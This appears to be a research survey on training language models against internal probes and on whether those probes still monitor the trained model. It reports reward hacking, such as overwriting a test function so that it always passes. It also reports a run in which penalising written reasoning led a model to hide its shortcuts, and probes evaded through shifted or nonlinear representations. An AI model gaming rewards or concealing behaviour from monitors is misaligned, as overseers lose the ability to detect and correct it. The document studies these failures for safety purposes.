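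### What the reward cost and whether the probes still worked

The reward calculations for the first 300 steps cost about $3,818 in computing. Prasad and colleagues estimate that Gemini with web search would have cost at least $344,064 for the same judgements, 90 times as much. The $3,818 doesn't include the cost of the labels. At the same price per search, checking five million claims twice in batches of ten would cost about $35,000, and grading the corrections and retractions would cost another $23,000. But a developer pays for the labels only once, and the total including them would still be less than a fifth of the Gemini estimate.

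Having Gemma grade responses in writing would take fewer resources. The researchers compared this with grading by probes, using the same 256 responses to each flagged claim, all from the untrained model. Choosing responses with the probes resolved about 34% of the false claims, while choosing them with Gemma's written grades resolved about 22%. In an earlier version of the project, a policy hallucinated more after being trained on Gemma's written grades. Gemma's activations were therefore a better guide to whether a response was right than its written judgement.

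The probes also remained accurate after training. The reward probes' success rates in choosing responses differed by at most one percentage point between the original model's activations and the trained policy's. The flagging probes caught 61% of the false claims in the trained policy's uninterrupted answers, compared with 62% in the original model's.

Goodfire takes this as evidence that changing behaviour was easier for the policy than changing its representations. But features were read only from the frozen copy during training, so the policy could not have increased its reward by changing its representations alone. The result shows that the representations did not drift much as a side effect. Whether training on internal signals makes later audits unreliable also depends on which other signals the developers keep out of training.

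### Reading a judge's activations instead of the policy's

A probe on a frozen copy is much like an ordinary reward model. The main difference is that developers train only the probe, whereas they usually train the whole reward model. Prasad and colleagues argue that a small probe has fewer ways to fit the labels for the wrong reasons, and that it needs fewer examples because the model already represents the relevant features.

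Xie, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Small Language Models as Judges for Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, applied the same idea to grading with rubrics. Their judge, the small open model Qwen3-1.7B, received a question, an answer and one criterion from the rubric. A linear probe on its last activation estimated whether the answer met the criterion. The reward combined these estimates using each criterion's weight. They trained the probe on 500 answers that GPT-4o had labelled for about $2.43.

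The policy was a different model, with 4 billion parameters. Training with the probe's reward raised the policy's score on science questions from 0.232 to 0.643, as graded by GPT-4o. Training with an 8-billion-parameter judge that wrote out its verdicts raised the score to 0.594, and the judging took 10.7 times as much computing time as with the probe. Judging is only part of training, so the whole run took 11.2 hours with the written verdicts, compared with 8.9 hours with the probe.

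Larger judges gave more accurate probes but not better policies:

| Judge | Agreement with GPT-4o's labels | Policy's score after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0.6B, probe | 0.793 | 0.562 |
| 1.7B, probe | 0.835 | 0.643 |
| 4B, probe | 0.851 | 0.588 |
| 8B, probe | 0.864 | 0.506 |
| 8B, written verdicts | 0.609 | 0.594 |

Agreement here is a version of the F1 score, averaged over criteria that answers met and criteria they did not. Xie and colleagues suggest that the larger probes too often gave scores close to the maximum. If every answer to a question scores 0.99, their training method, GRPO, cannot favour one over another. A developer who chose the probe that was most accurate on stored examples would have picked the worst of the four for training.

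GPT-4o supplied both the labels and the final scores, so the policy might have learned to raise GPT-4o's scores without writing better answers. Two checks suggest that the improvement was at least partly real. In a blind comparison, members of the research team preferred the trained policy's answers to the original policy's on 72 of 100 questions. The policy's accuracy on a separate multiple-choice science test also rose, from 33.5% to 38.8%.

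This method uses internal measurements, but they come from the judge, so they are not evidence of what the policy believed.

### When the task itself rewards cheating

In both of these studies, the probe supplied the main reward. Developers may instead want a probe to suppress bad behaviour that another part of the reward encourages. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tested this use of a probe on a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model. Reward hacking means exploiting a flaw in the reward to score well without doing the task. In the paper's coding environment, the model could do this by replacing the function that tests its program with one that always passes.

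Passing the tests earned 3 points and writing valid code earned 0.5. The researchers trained a probe on other examples of bad behaviour, ran it on the activations of the model being trained, and subtracted a penalty whenever the probe flagged an answer. In most of the ten training runs, the model still learned to hack. Its real coding ability finished slightly below where it started.

A simple calculation shows what a penalty has to achieve. Suppose a detector judges a share a of both honest and dishonest answers correctly, the penalty is 3 points, and an honest attempt succeeds with probability p. The average rewards are

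hack: 3.5 − 3a

honest attempt: 0.5 + 3p − 3(1 − a)

If a is 90% and p is 35%, a hack earns 0.8 and an honest attempt earns 1.25. The two earn the same when a is 82.5%, so by this calculation hacking earns more if the detector is less accurate than that.

The calculation assumes that the detector's errors are random. Wong and colleagues simulated such detectors by randomly flipping some of the correct labels. Simulated detectors with 70% or 90% accuracy did at least as well as real monitors whose accuracy before training was equal or higher. A real probe's errors follow patterns, so a policy that tries many answers can find the kinds of hack that the probe misses. The probe's accuracy then falls during training, so its accuracy measured beforehand overstates the protection it gives.

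Easier problems raise p, which makes honest work more rewarding. If p were 50%, hacking would stop being worthwhile at a detector accuracy of 75%. Even with no detector, easier problems cut the share of runs that ended in hacking from 100% to 60%. A probe trained on hacks from earlier runs in the same environment also suppressed hacking, but the researchers first had to let the model hack and know how to recognise it.

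Another option was to drop flagged answers from training instead of penalising them. This gives the policy less information about what the probe detects, and the probe's readings stayed stable. Some models still learned hacks that the probe had never been able to detect.

In a medical advice environment, the model could earn partial credit by agreeing with a patient's wrong diagnosis. Adding a penalty from a probe did not change how often it did this. When the researchers instead dropped the answers the probe flagged, lowered its threshold and used easier questions, the rate fell by 22 percentage points, to about that of a model trained without the partial credit. Medical accuracy fell slightly.

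### Why some feature rewards work and others fail

A third environment, in which the model wrote short biographies, is the closest comparison with RLFR because both targeted invented facts. Even the improved probe method reduced them by only 9 points, while a strong text judge, with a lower threshold and easier subjects, reduced them by 86 points. The probe caught 68% of false claims in its training data but only about 30% of those that emerged as the model learned to hack.

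The two projects differed in several ways that probably matter. RLFR's probes were trained on millions of claims from Gemma's own answers to the same kind of question, whereas the biography probe was trained on other data. The biography reward also increased when the model included more facts, so the model was rewarded for every invention the probe missed. RLFR rewarded the model only for dealing with claims already flagged, so an undetected false claim brought no reward. RLFR's frozen copy also prevented the policy from increasing its reward by changing its own activations. No experiment has varied these factors one at a time across both settings, so their relative importance is unknown.

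A feature can also be a poor reward when it is used only to choose actions, without any training. *When Internal Feedback Goodharts*, a 2026 robotics paper, tested this in simulation with sparse autoencoder features from Octo-Base, a robot control model. The features responded to the task and its stage, and in a small pilot they were associated with success. The researchers then generated several possible sequences of actions and chose the one with the highest feature reward. This raised the reward well above that of randomly chosen actions, but the robot succeeded in only one of four episodes, the same as with random choice, compared with all four under its normal controls.

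Four episodes are far too few to measure a success rate, but the result is still a useful counterexample because the model had no chance to adapt to the reward. The features probably accompanied success without contributing to it, which would explain why choosing actions that activated them did not help. By contrast, Prasad and colleagues had Gemini check whether the responses with high probe scores were right. Developers need to run a similar test of the outcome they care about on outputs chosen for their high scores, because a feature that predicts success in ordinary outputs may not predict it in those.

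### Probe scores in the loss

In *Probe-based Fine-tuning for reducing Toxicity*, Wehner and Fritz (2025) used similar probes in two ways, which makes the two easier to compare. They trained linear probes to detect abusive language in the activations of Gemma-3-1B, using labels from an existing text classifier.

In one experiment, the model wrote five responses to each of 10,000 abusive comments. A probe picked the least and most toxic response to each comment, and DPO trained the model to prefer the less toxic one. The share of toxic responses fell from 23% to 14%. It fell to 11% when a text classifier picked the pairs instead, which is unsurprising, since toxicity is visible in text and the same classifier measured the result. The probe was still highly accurate after training (AUROC 97.7%). As in the DPO version of SOLiD, no gradient passed through the probe.

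In the other experiment, Wehner and Fritz fine-tuned the model on abusive comments and added the probe's score to the loss, hoping the model would learn from the text without becoming abusive. Ordinary fine-tuning raised the toxicity rate from 22% to 38%, and fine-tuning with the penalty raised it to 35%. They measured toxicity on 100 prompts after a single training run, so the difference is three responses and could easily be noise. Much stronger penalties did not reliably help either.

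The two experiments had different goals, so the poor result doesn't prove that gradients through a probe are useless. One trained the model to avoid toxic responses. The other trained it to reproduce toxic comments and penalised it for representing them as toxic, so the main loss conflicted with the penalty, much as the task reward conflicted with the probe in the coding environment.

A more selective penalty might interfere less with learning. *BLOCK-EM* (2026) addresses emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure code, makes a model behave badly on unrelated topics. The method identifies sparse autoencoder features that contribute to the bad behaviour. During fine-tuning, it compares their values with those in a frozen copy of the original model and penalises only movement in the harmful direction, so the model can still change in other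 ways. If a harmful feature had the value 0.4 in the original, the penalty applies at 0.7 but not at 0.3. However, the misalignment can return if training continues for long enough.

### Removing a concept while the model learns

Concept ablation fine-tuning, which Casademunt and colleagues introduced in 2025, prevents the model from using a concept during training. Researchers first use interpretability tools to find a direction d in the model's activations that represents an unwanted concept. At every forward pass of fine-tuning, they subtract the part of the activation h that lies along it:

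new h = h − (h·d) × d

where d has length 1. If h is (1.5, 0.5) and d is (0.6, 0.8), then h·d is 0.9 + 0.4 = 1.3. Subtracting 1.3 × (0.6, 0.8) leaves (0.72, −0.54), which has no component along d. The model can't reduce its loss by relying on the concept at that layer, so gradient descent has to find another way to fit the examples. After training, the researchers stop the subtraction and test the model as normal.

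SHIFT similarly fixed gender features at zero and retrained the classifier that confused profession with gender. Its changes stayed in place after retraining, whereas concept ablation is meant to affect only what the model learns. Both methods depend on someone identifying the right features, but neither requires labelled examples of the bad behaviour in the training data.

According to *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (2026), the original experiments reduced emergent misalignment from insecure code about tenfold on a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and sixfold on a 24-billion-parameter Mistral model. Later work supports the basic result. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) summarises experiments by Drake and Eberstadt in which removing a direction linked to a misaligned persona cut the rate of bad answers from 4.75% to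 1.6%, while the model still learned the narrow coding skill. Removing a random direction left the rate at 4.4%, so the effect depended on which direction was removed.

Pushing activations away from the unwanted direction, instead of just removing it, had the opposite effect, raising misalignment from about 24% to about 51% in one of Drake and Eberstadt's experiments. A plausible explanation is that the training examples reward the bad persona, so the model learns to counteract the push, and this learned change remains when the intervention stops. If the direction is removed completely, pushing back doesn't help the model fit the training examples.

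The same reasoning explains why preventative steering adds the unwanted direction during fine-tuning. If the intervention already supplies the trait that the examples call for, fine-tuning pushes the model less toward learning it. *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering* (2026) tested this on examples that raised the rate of an unwanted trait to between 89% and 100%. Steering kept the model's answers coherent but only partly suppressed the trait. It also changed how readily models refused harmful requests, usually for the better.

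Concept ablation removed only a modest part of the traces that *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* found in models trained on a single theme. Stopping training early is a much simpler alternative. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) found that, in runs that eventually produced emergent misalignment, models had learned on average 93% of the coding task before the misalignment appeared. The paper credits concept ablation with a better balance between learning the task and avoiding misalignment, but developers have to find the right directions again for each model.

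## Which internal signals to train on and which to keep for testing

Prasad and colleagues' probes still worked after training, but their policy could not raise its reward by changing its activations alone. Policies in other setups can, so some researchers want developers to keep internal signals out of training and use them only to test the finished model. Others reply that developers would then be giving up useful training methods to protect tests that may keep working anyway, or may not be good enough to be worth protecting.

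### The held-out argument

The case for keeping internal signals out of training has three premises:

1. When training optimises a measure, the measure can stop tracking what developers meant it to track. This is Goodhart's law.
2. Developers already optimise behaviour, so internal signals are among the few checks that training has not touched.
3. Training on one internal signal is likely to spoil others as well.

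If all three are true, a developer who trains on internal signals may lose the last independent test of the model.

Suppose a probe catches 80 of a model's 100 lies, and developers train the model until the probe flags nothing. Half of the 80 become honest answers, and the other half become lies that the probe misses. Together with the 20 it missed originally, that leaves 60 lies, none of which the probe flags. A separate probe that was unaffected by the training and catches 80% of lies would flag 48 of them. If the training has made that probe miss the lies too, the model will look completely honest.

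The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz called this kind of training "the most forbidden technique" in 2025. The LessWrong forum post *goodfire and training on interpretability* warns that optimisation pressure on an interpretability technique eventually degrades it. A critic commenting on Nanda's *It Is Reasonable To Research How To Use Model Internals In Training* (2026) argues that training on internals differs from training on outputs. Developers who train on outputs can still check the written reasoning that led to them, and then the activations. If they train on the activations too and the bad behaviour disappears, they can't tell whether the model has improved or its activations now hide the problem.

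### Google's accidental penalty on written reasoning

This can happen one step earlier, in written reasoning. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for taking shortcuts accidentally applied to the model's reasoning. Shortcuts that the model discussed openly fell by 61%, but the share it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

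Cheng (2026), in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, quotes more detail from the company's safety report, *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026). The 61% refers to how often hacking-related words appeared in the reasoning. Over the same period, solution features that tend to accompany reward hacking became 26% more common. The run was small, and Google did not use it for any production model. In a comparable run in which the reasoning was no longer visible, talk of hacking stayed roughly constant, so the penalty probably caused the fall.

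Suppose the number of hacks also rose by 26%, from 100 to 126. Silent hacks would then have risen from about 11 to 46, while hacks that the reasoning mentioned would have fallen from 89 to 80. Words about hacking fell by more than half, so the model probably also wrote less about the hacks it did mention. A developer who counted only those words would have thought the problem had shrunk when it had grown.

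Google's policy is to avoid training against its monitors or using their output as a training signal, according to a passage Mowshowitz quotes in *Gemini 4 Argon: The Model and Safety Cards*. The policy's stated purpose is to keep written reasoning useful for monitoring.

The incident is good evidence for the first premise when applied to written reasoning, but only partly supports it for activations. A model can often take a shortcut without describing it in its reasoning. Activations, however, carry out the computation, so a model that takes a shortcut on purpose has to represent something about it somewhere in them. If the written reasoning omits the shortcut, even a better monitor may find no sign of it in the text, but developers can still look for it by fitting a new probe to the same activations.

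Activations are, though, more exposed to training pressure than text in one way, because a gradient through a probe acts on them directly, whereas a penalty on text can only make some samples more likely than others.

### Replies to the held-out argument

Nanda objects that the rule singles out internals, when all training optimises some proxy for good behaviour. By convention, developers optimise outputs, avoid optimising written reasoning and ignore internals, but Nanda sees no reason in principle for this division. Outputs and written reasoning are both text, and it was not obvious beforehand that training on one would do more harm than training on the other. This is a fair argument for running experiments, but it doesn't answer the second premise. Developers want an untouched signal because the signals they already optimise are imperfect proxies.

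Nanda's case against the third premise is stronger. Interpretability is a large collection of methods that need not all fail together. If linear probes stop working, nonlinear probes or activation oracles may still work, and if a probe for one concept breaks, probes for other concepts may not.

The outcome also depends on what else the model could learn. Gradient descent generally finds the easiest way to lower the loss. A probe has to be very robust if the model can do well on a task only by defeating it, but if the model can also do well in a way that developers want, the probe only has to be harder to defeat than that solution is to learn. This may be why concept ablation works, and why Wong and colleagues' coding model hacked less often when the problems were easier.

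Some aims may also be easier to express through a model's internals than through its outputs. One example is that a model should not behave well merely because it knows it is in training. Nanda also doubts that interpretability is yet a test worth protecting, and reported in February 2026 not trusting any existing lie detector. The best probes described earlier still missed about 60% of lies about hidden goals at a 2% false positive rate. But by Nanda's earlier argument, an imperfect method is still worth having if it catches what other methods miss.

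The critic expects companies to adopt a method as soon as it is useful, without checking whether it hides problems, unless somebody has already shown that it does. The critic cites the precedent of models' written reasoning, which Anthropic originally trained on. It took a paper from OpenAI to show that optimising it was risky. Nanda replies that outside researchers could easily test whether a method hides problems, and that companies will be slow to add probes to their complicated training systems. Another commenter thinks adding probes would take a few days at most.

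These positions are closer than they look. Nanda is defending research and doesn't claim to know whether using internals to train the most capable models would do more good than harm. The critics mainly fear what companies would do with the results.

A system might avoid this conflict if it stored beliefs and desires separately, and a reward based on its beliefs could change only its desires. Training could not then directly alter the representations that an interpretability tool reads. Human compassion may work a little like this, since believing that a distant friend is suffering is painful, but the pain does not directly delete the belief. Current language models have no such division. Even in a system with one, a deceptive plan that happened to escape the tool would earn more reward and become more common.

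### Whether a probe survives its own use in training

In a language model, the nearest equivalent is to control how a probe's score reaches the weights. Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, tested this at Goodfire, which develops such methods and so has an interest in the answer. In reinforcement learning, they split the effect of a probe penalty into two parts:

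effect of penalty = change in which responses the model writes + change in the score of a given response

Suppose a model cheats on a coding task, and a probe gives the cheating answer a score of 0.88. Training can lower the probe's scores by changing which responses the model writes, so that it cheats less often, or by changing how a given response scores, so that the same cheating answer gets 0.3. The second change has a direct gradient only if developers backpropagate through the probe.

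In the runs that Fel and colleagues evaluated, the original probe stayed largely reliable when no gradient passed through its score. When a gradient did pass through the score, training still suppressed reward hacking, but the original probe became much less accurate. A new linear probe, fitted to the trained model's activations, could detect the hacking again. New linear probes were also enough to detect flattery after a related method had reduced it in language models of 7 to 32 billion parameters.

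Even with the gradient blocked, the policy can find bad answers that the probe misses, as Wong and colleagues' coding model did.

A claim that a model is still "monitorable" depends on what the monitor may change, so Fel and colleagues define five levels:

1. Use the original probe.
2. Fit a new linear probe at the same layer.
3. Fit a nonlinear probe at the same layer.
4. Read a different layer.
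5. Have a different model judge the input or output.

Success at level 5 shows nothing about whether the trained model's own activations are still readable.

An experiment with image classifiers shows why the other levels matter. In the training pictures, every waterbird had water behind it and every landbird had land, so the background predicted the label as well as the bird did, the same problem as with SHIFT's professors and nurses. Fel and colleagues found a direction in the activations that represented the background and penalised the classifier for relying on it. Accuracy on the combination of bird and background it handled worst rose from 51.6% to between 93% and 97.7%.

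Under some of the methods they compared, the original background probe stopped working, for one of three reasons:

- The background moved to another direction. In a model with two numbers per activation, it might move from the first number to the second, where the old probe does not look. A new linear probe can find it.
- The classifier stopped representing the background at that layer, so no probe there could recover it.
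- The background took a nonlinear form. For example, water could be (1, 1) or (−1, −1), and land (1, −1) or (−1, 1). Both average (0, 0), so a linear probe has an AUROC of 50%, but the product of the two numbers is always 1 for water and −1 for land.

The nonlinear form appeared after the researchers applied LEACE at a middle layer to erase whatever linear probes could read there. A new linear probe at that layer had an AUROC of 59%, while a nonlinear one scored above 98%. Two layers later, linear probes could detect the background again. An auditor who used only linear probes at the middle layer would have wrongly concluded that the information was gone.

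The form of the penalty also mattered. One version penalised how strongly the classifier's answer responded to the background, and the original probe could still detect the background almost perfectly. Another multiplied that response by the amount of background in the activation, and the classifier reduced this penalty by not representing the background at all. Developers who want a concept to stay visible should therefore penalise a model for relying on the concept but not for representing it.

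### Frozen and regularly retrained probes

When a model's representation of a concept shifts during training, developers can refit the probe to match. In the bird experiment, recomputing the background direction every 50 steps raised worst-group accuracy from about 85% to 95%.

*Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (Libon et al., 2026) compares training language models against frozen and updated probes. The models had no safeguards against harmful requests, and they included a version of Llama 3 8B whose refusals had been disabled. At each training step, the model wrote answers, a probe scored the model's activations for harmfulness, and the gradient passed through the probe into the model. A KL penalty limited other changes to the model.

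With frozen probes, the training loss fell to zero, but the models kept giving harmful help. Their scores stayed above 0.40 on StrongREJECT, which rates how useful a harmful answer is. Updating the probes after every step reduced the harm substantially. In a separate honesty experiment, training Qwen3-14B with updated probes raised its score on the MASK benchmark from 0.47 to between 0.63 and 0.75, depending on the type of probe.

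The harmfulness training had odd side effects. When asked how to make a bomb, one trained model took "bomb" to mean a delicious dish and gave a recipe for chicken fajitas. The selected models explicitly refused at most 1% of harmful requests, and much of what they wrote instead was garbled, although the honesty models stayed coherent. A probe can penalise a bad answer, but it does not specify what the model should write instead.

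Nanda expects probes that are updated during training to work better than frozen ones, but he worries about them more. A model trained against a frozen probe learns to avoid one direction, and developers can probably fit another probe afterwards. If the probe keeps following the concept, training pressures the model to represent the concept in a form that no probe can read. A commenter disagrees, arguing that a concept that has already moved to another linear direction will probably do so again.

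The evidence so far is mixed. New linear probes on Libon and colleagues' trained models had AUROCs of 85% to 90% for harmfulness and 98% to 99% for dishonesty, within three percentage points of those on the original models. This is reassuring, but the main test used labelled text from the same source as the training probes. It shows that the models still distinguished harmful from harmless text, and it is weaker evidence that a probe would catch the models' own remaining misbehaviour. Fel and colleagues' analysis gives some support to Nanda's worry, because it shows that repeatedly refreshing a linear erasure can strengthen the nonlinear form of a concept.

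Fel and colleagues also revisited the harmfulness experiment with a fixed direction applied to a frozen copy of the original model, and used the score only as a reward.

| Training signal | Effect on behaviour | Monitoring afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen probe, with gradient (Libon and colleagues) | Harmful help continued | A new probe worked |
| Updated probe, with gradient (Libon and colleagues) | Less harm, more honesty | A new linear probe worked |
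| Fixed direction on a frozen copy, reward only (Fel and colleagues) | Less harm than with updated probes, at equal usefulness | Better than with updated probes |

So for harmfulness, developers may be able to get both good behaviour and a working monitor. A frozen copy of the model is also simpler to run than a probe that needs constant updates. But like SOLiD's probe, it can't reveal a goal the policy acquires later.

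A frozen probe can also be used to filter out bad samples. *Drop the Act* (2026) used one to discourage reasoning that a model writes for show after it has settled on an answer. The probe's AUROC stayed at 100% throughout training, while the amount of such reasoning fell.

Probes can also fail when nobody trains against them. In *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (2026), probes fitted to a model partway through its training performed almost at chance within 1,500 further steps. The researchers repaired them without labels by running the same inputs through the old and new versions of the model and fitting a linear map with a constant shift between the two sets of activations. A held-out probe that stops flagging anything may therefore just be out of date.

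### A pipeline assembled from published parts

The main parts of the pipeline below come from published work, but nobody appears to have run them together. Suppose a company wants a coding assistant to report honestly on what it has done.

The safest signals to train on are those for faults that developers can also check in another way, because developers would then notice if the signal stopped working. A probe for factual errors is one example, since developers can check its results with a web search. They should reserve for testing the signals for faults that are hard to check otherwise, such as lies about hidden goals. The separation won't be perfect, because a probe for errors and a lie detector may depend on some of the same representations.

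| Stage | What developers reserve | What should stop the process |
|---|---|---|
| Expert labels | Some labelled answers, including one whole kind of lie | Experts often disagree, or change their labels when they learn more |
| Probe validation | Cases where the truth differs from the expected answer | The true positive rate may be below 90%, or the probe ranks these cases backwards |
| Guided labelling | Expert checks of randomly chosen unflagged answers | Experts find many more missed lies than validation predicted |
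| Training | Written reasoning, and lie detectors on the policy's own activations | Reward rises but expert-checked honesty does not |
| Held-out probes | One detector that nobody has yet run on the trained model | No linear probe at the original layer still works |
| Behavioural tests | Situations unlike those used in training | Testers can reproduce a serious lie, or the answers have become useless |
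| Release decision | The unused detector, for a single final check | The final check fails |

When developers reserve expert-labelled answers for testing, they can follow the rules in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators* (2026), which tested image generators that judge their own pictures. The researchers fixed 300 test cases before training, used the same cases at every checkpoint and never let them affect the reward. Because the test stays the same, a fall in a detector's score reflects a change in the detector or the model.

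To validate a probe, developers need the reserved cases in which the truth and the expected answer differ, because ordinary test cases would not expose an inverted probe like Jayabahu's.

The number of test cases matters too. If a probe catches 95 of 100 lies reserved for testing, its true positive rate could plausibly be from 89% to 98%, so the developers can't be sure that it exceeds the 90% that Cundy and Gleave recommend. If it catches 285 of 300, the range narrows to between 92% and 97%.

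**Guided labelling.** This stage adds random checks to SOLiD to test whether the probe works as well on this data as it did in validation. Suppose the probe flags 1,080 of 10,000 answers, and experts confirm that 900 of them are lies. If the probe's true positive rate is 90%, there should be about 100 lies among the 8,920 unflagged answers, and a random sample of 500 of those answers should contain five or six. If experts find 20 in the sample, the probe has probably missed about 360 lies, and its true positive rate is closer to 72%. That is near the rate at which SOLiD's reinforcement learning runs began to produce mostly deceptive models.

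The labels can train the model through DPO, or through reinforcement learning with a strong KL penalty. If the developers add a feature reward, it should come from a frozen copy, with no gradient through the probe. *Why2Speak* (2026) is a small published example of keeping other probes back for testing. It trained a model to decide when to intervene, with a reward of 1 for a correct decision and 1.3 if cutting the reasoning short would have changed the decision, and used activation probes only to evaluate the result. During training, developers should also look for shortcuts in the code itself, because in Google's run, talk about hacking fell while hacking rose.

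**Held-out probes.** Developers can go through the first four of Fel and colleagues' levels in order. If only the original probe fails, the concept has probably moved, and they can realign or refit the probe. They should then reset its threshold, since Bottman and Oblomkov's probe still ranked examples as well as before, but its old threshold had become useless. If only a nonlinear probe or another layer still reveals the concept, training has made it harder to monitor, and developers need to find out how before they continue. If nothing reveals it, the model may have lost the concept or may represent it in a way that nobody has tested for. Probes trained on the same labels can miss the same lies, so at least one should be trained on different data.

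Behavioural tests need to measure usefulness as well as honesty, because a model that writes garbled text could otherwise pass. If a held-out probe flags an answer, testers can vary the situation and look for a lie that other people can verify. If they find none, the flag still counts against releasing the model.

**Release decision.** Developers should write down the threshold for the final check before they run it, and a failure should not simply send them back to train another version and try again. Suppose a detector wrongly passes 20% of dishonest models. If a company trains five dishonest versions, releases the first that passes, and the detector's errors are independent, the chance that it releases one of them is

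1 − 0.8⁵ = 67%

Choosing among models by the detector's results is a form of optimisation, even though no gradient passes through the detector. After a failure, developers have to find and fix the cause, and they need a fresh detector to check the next version.
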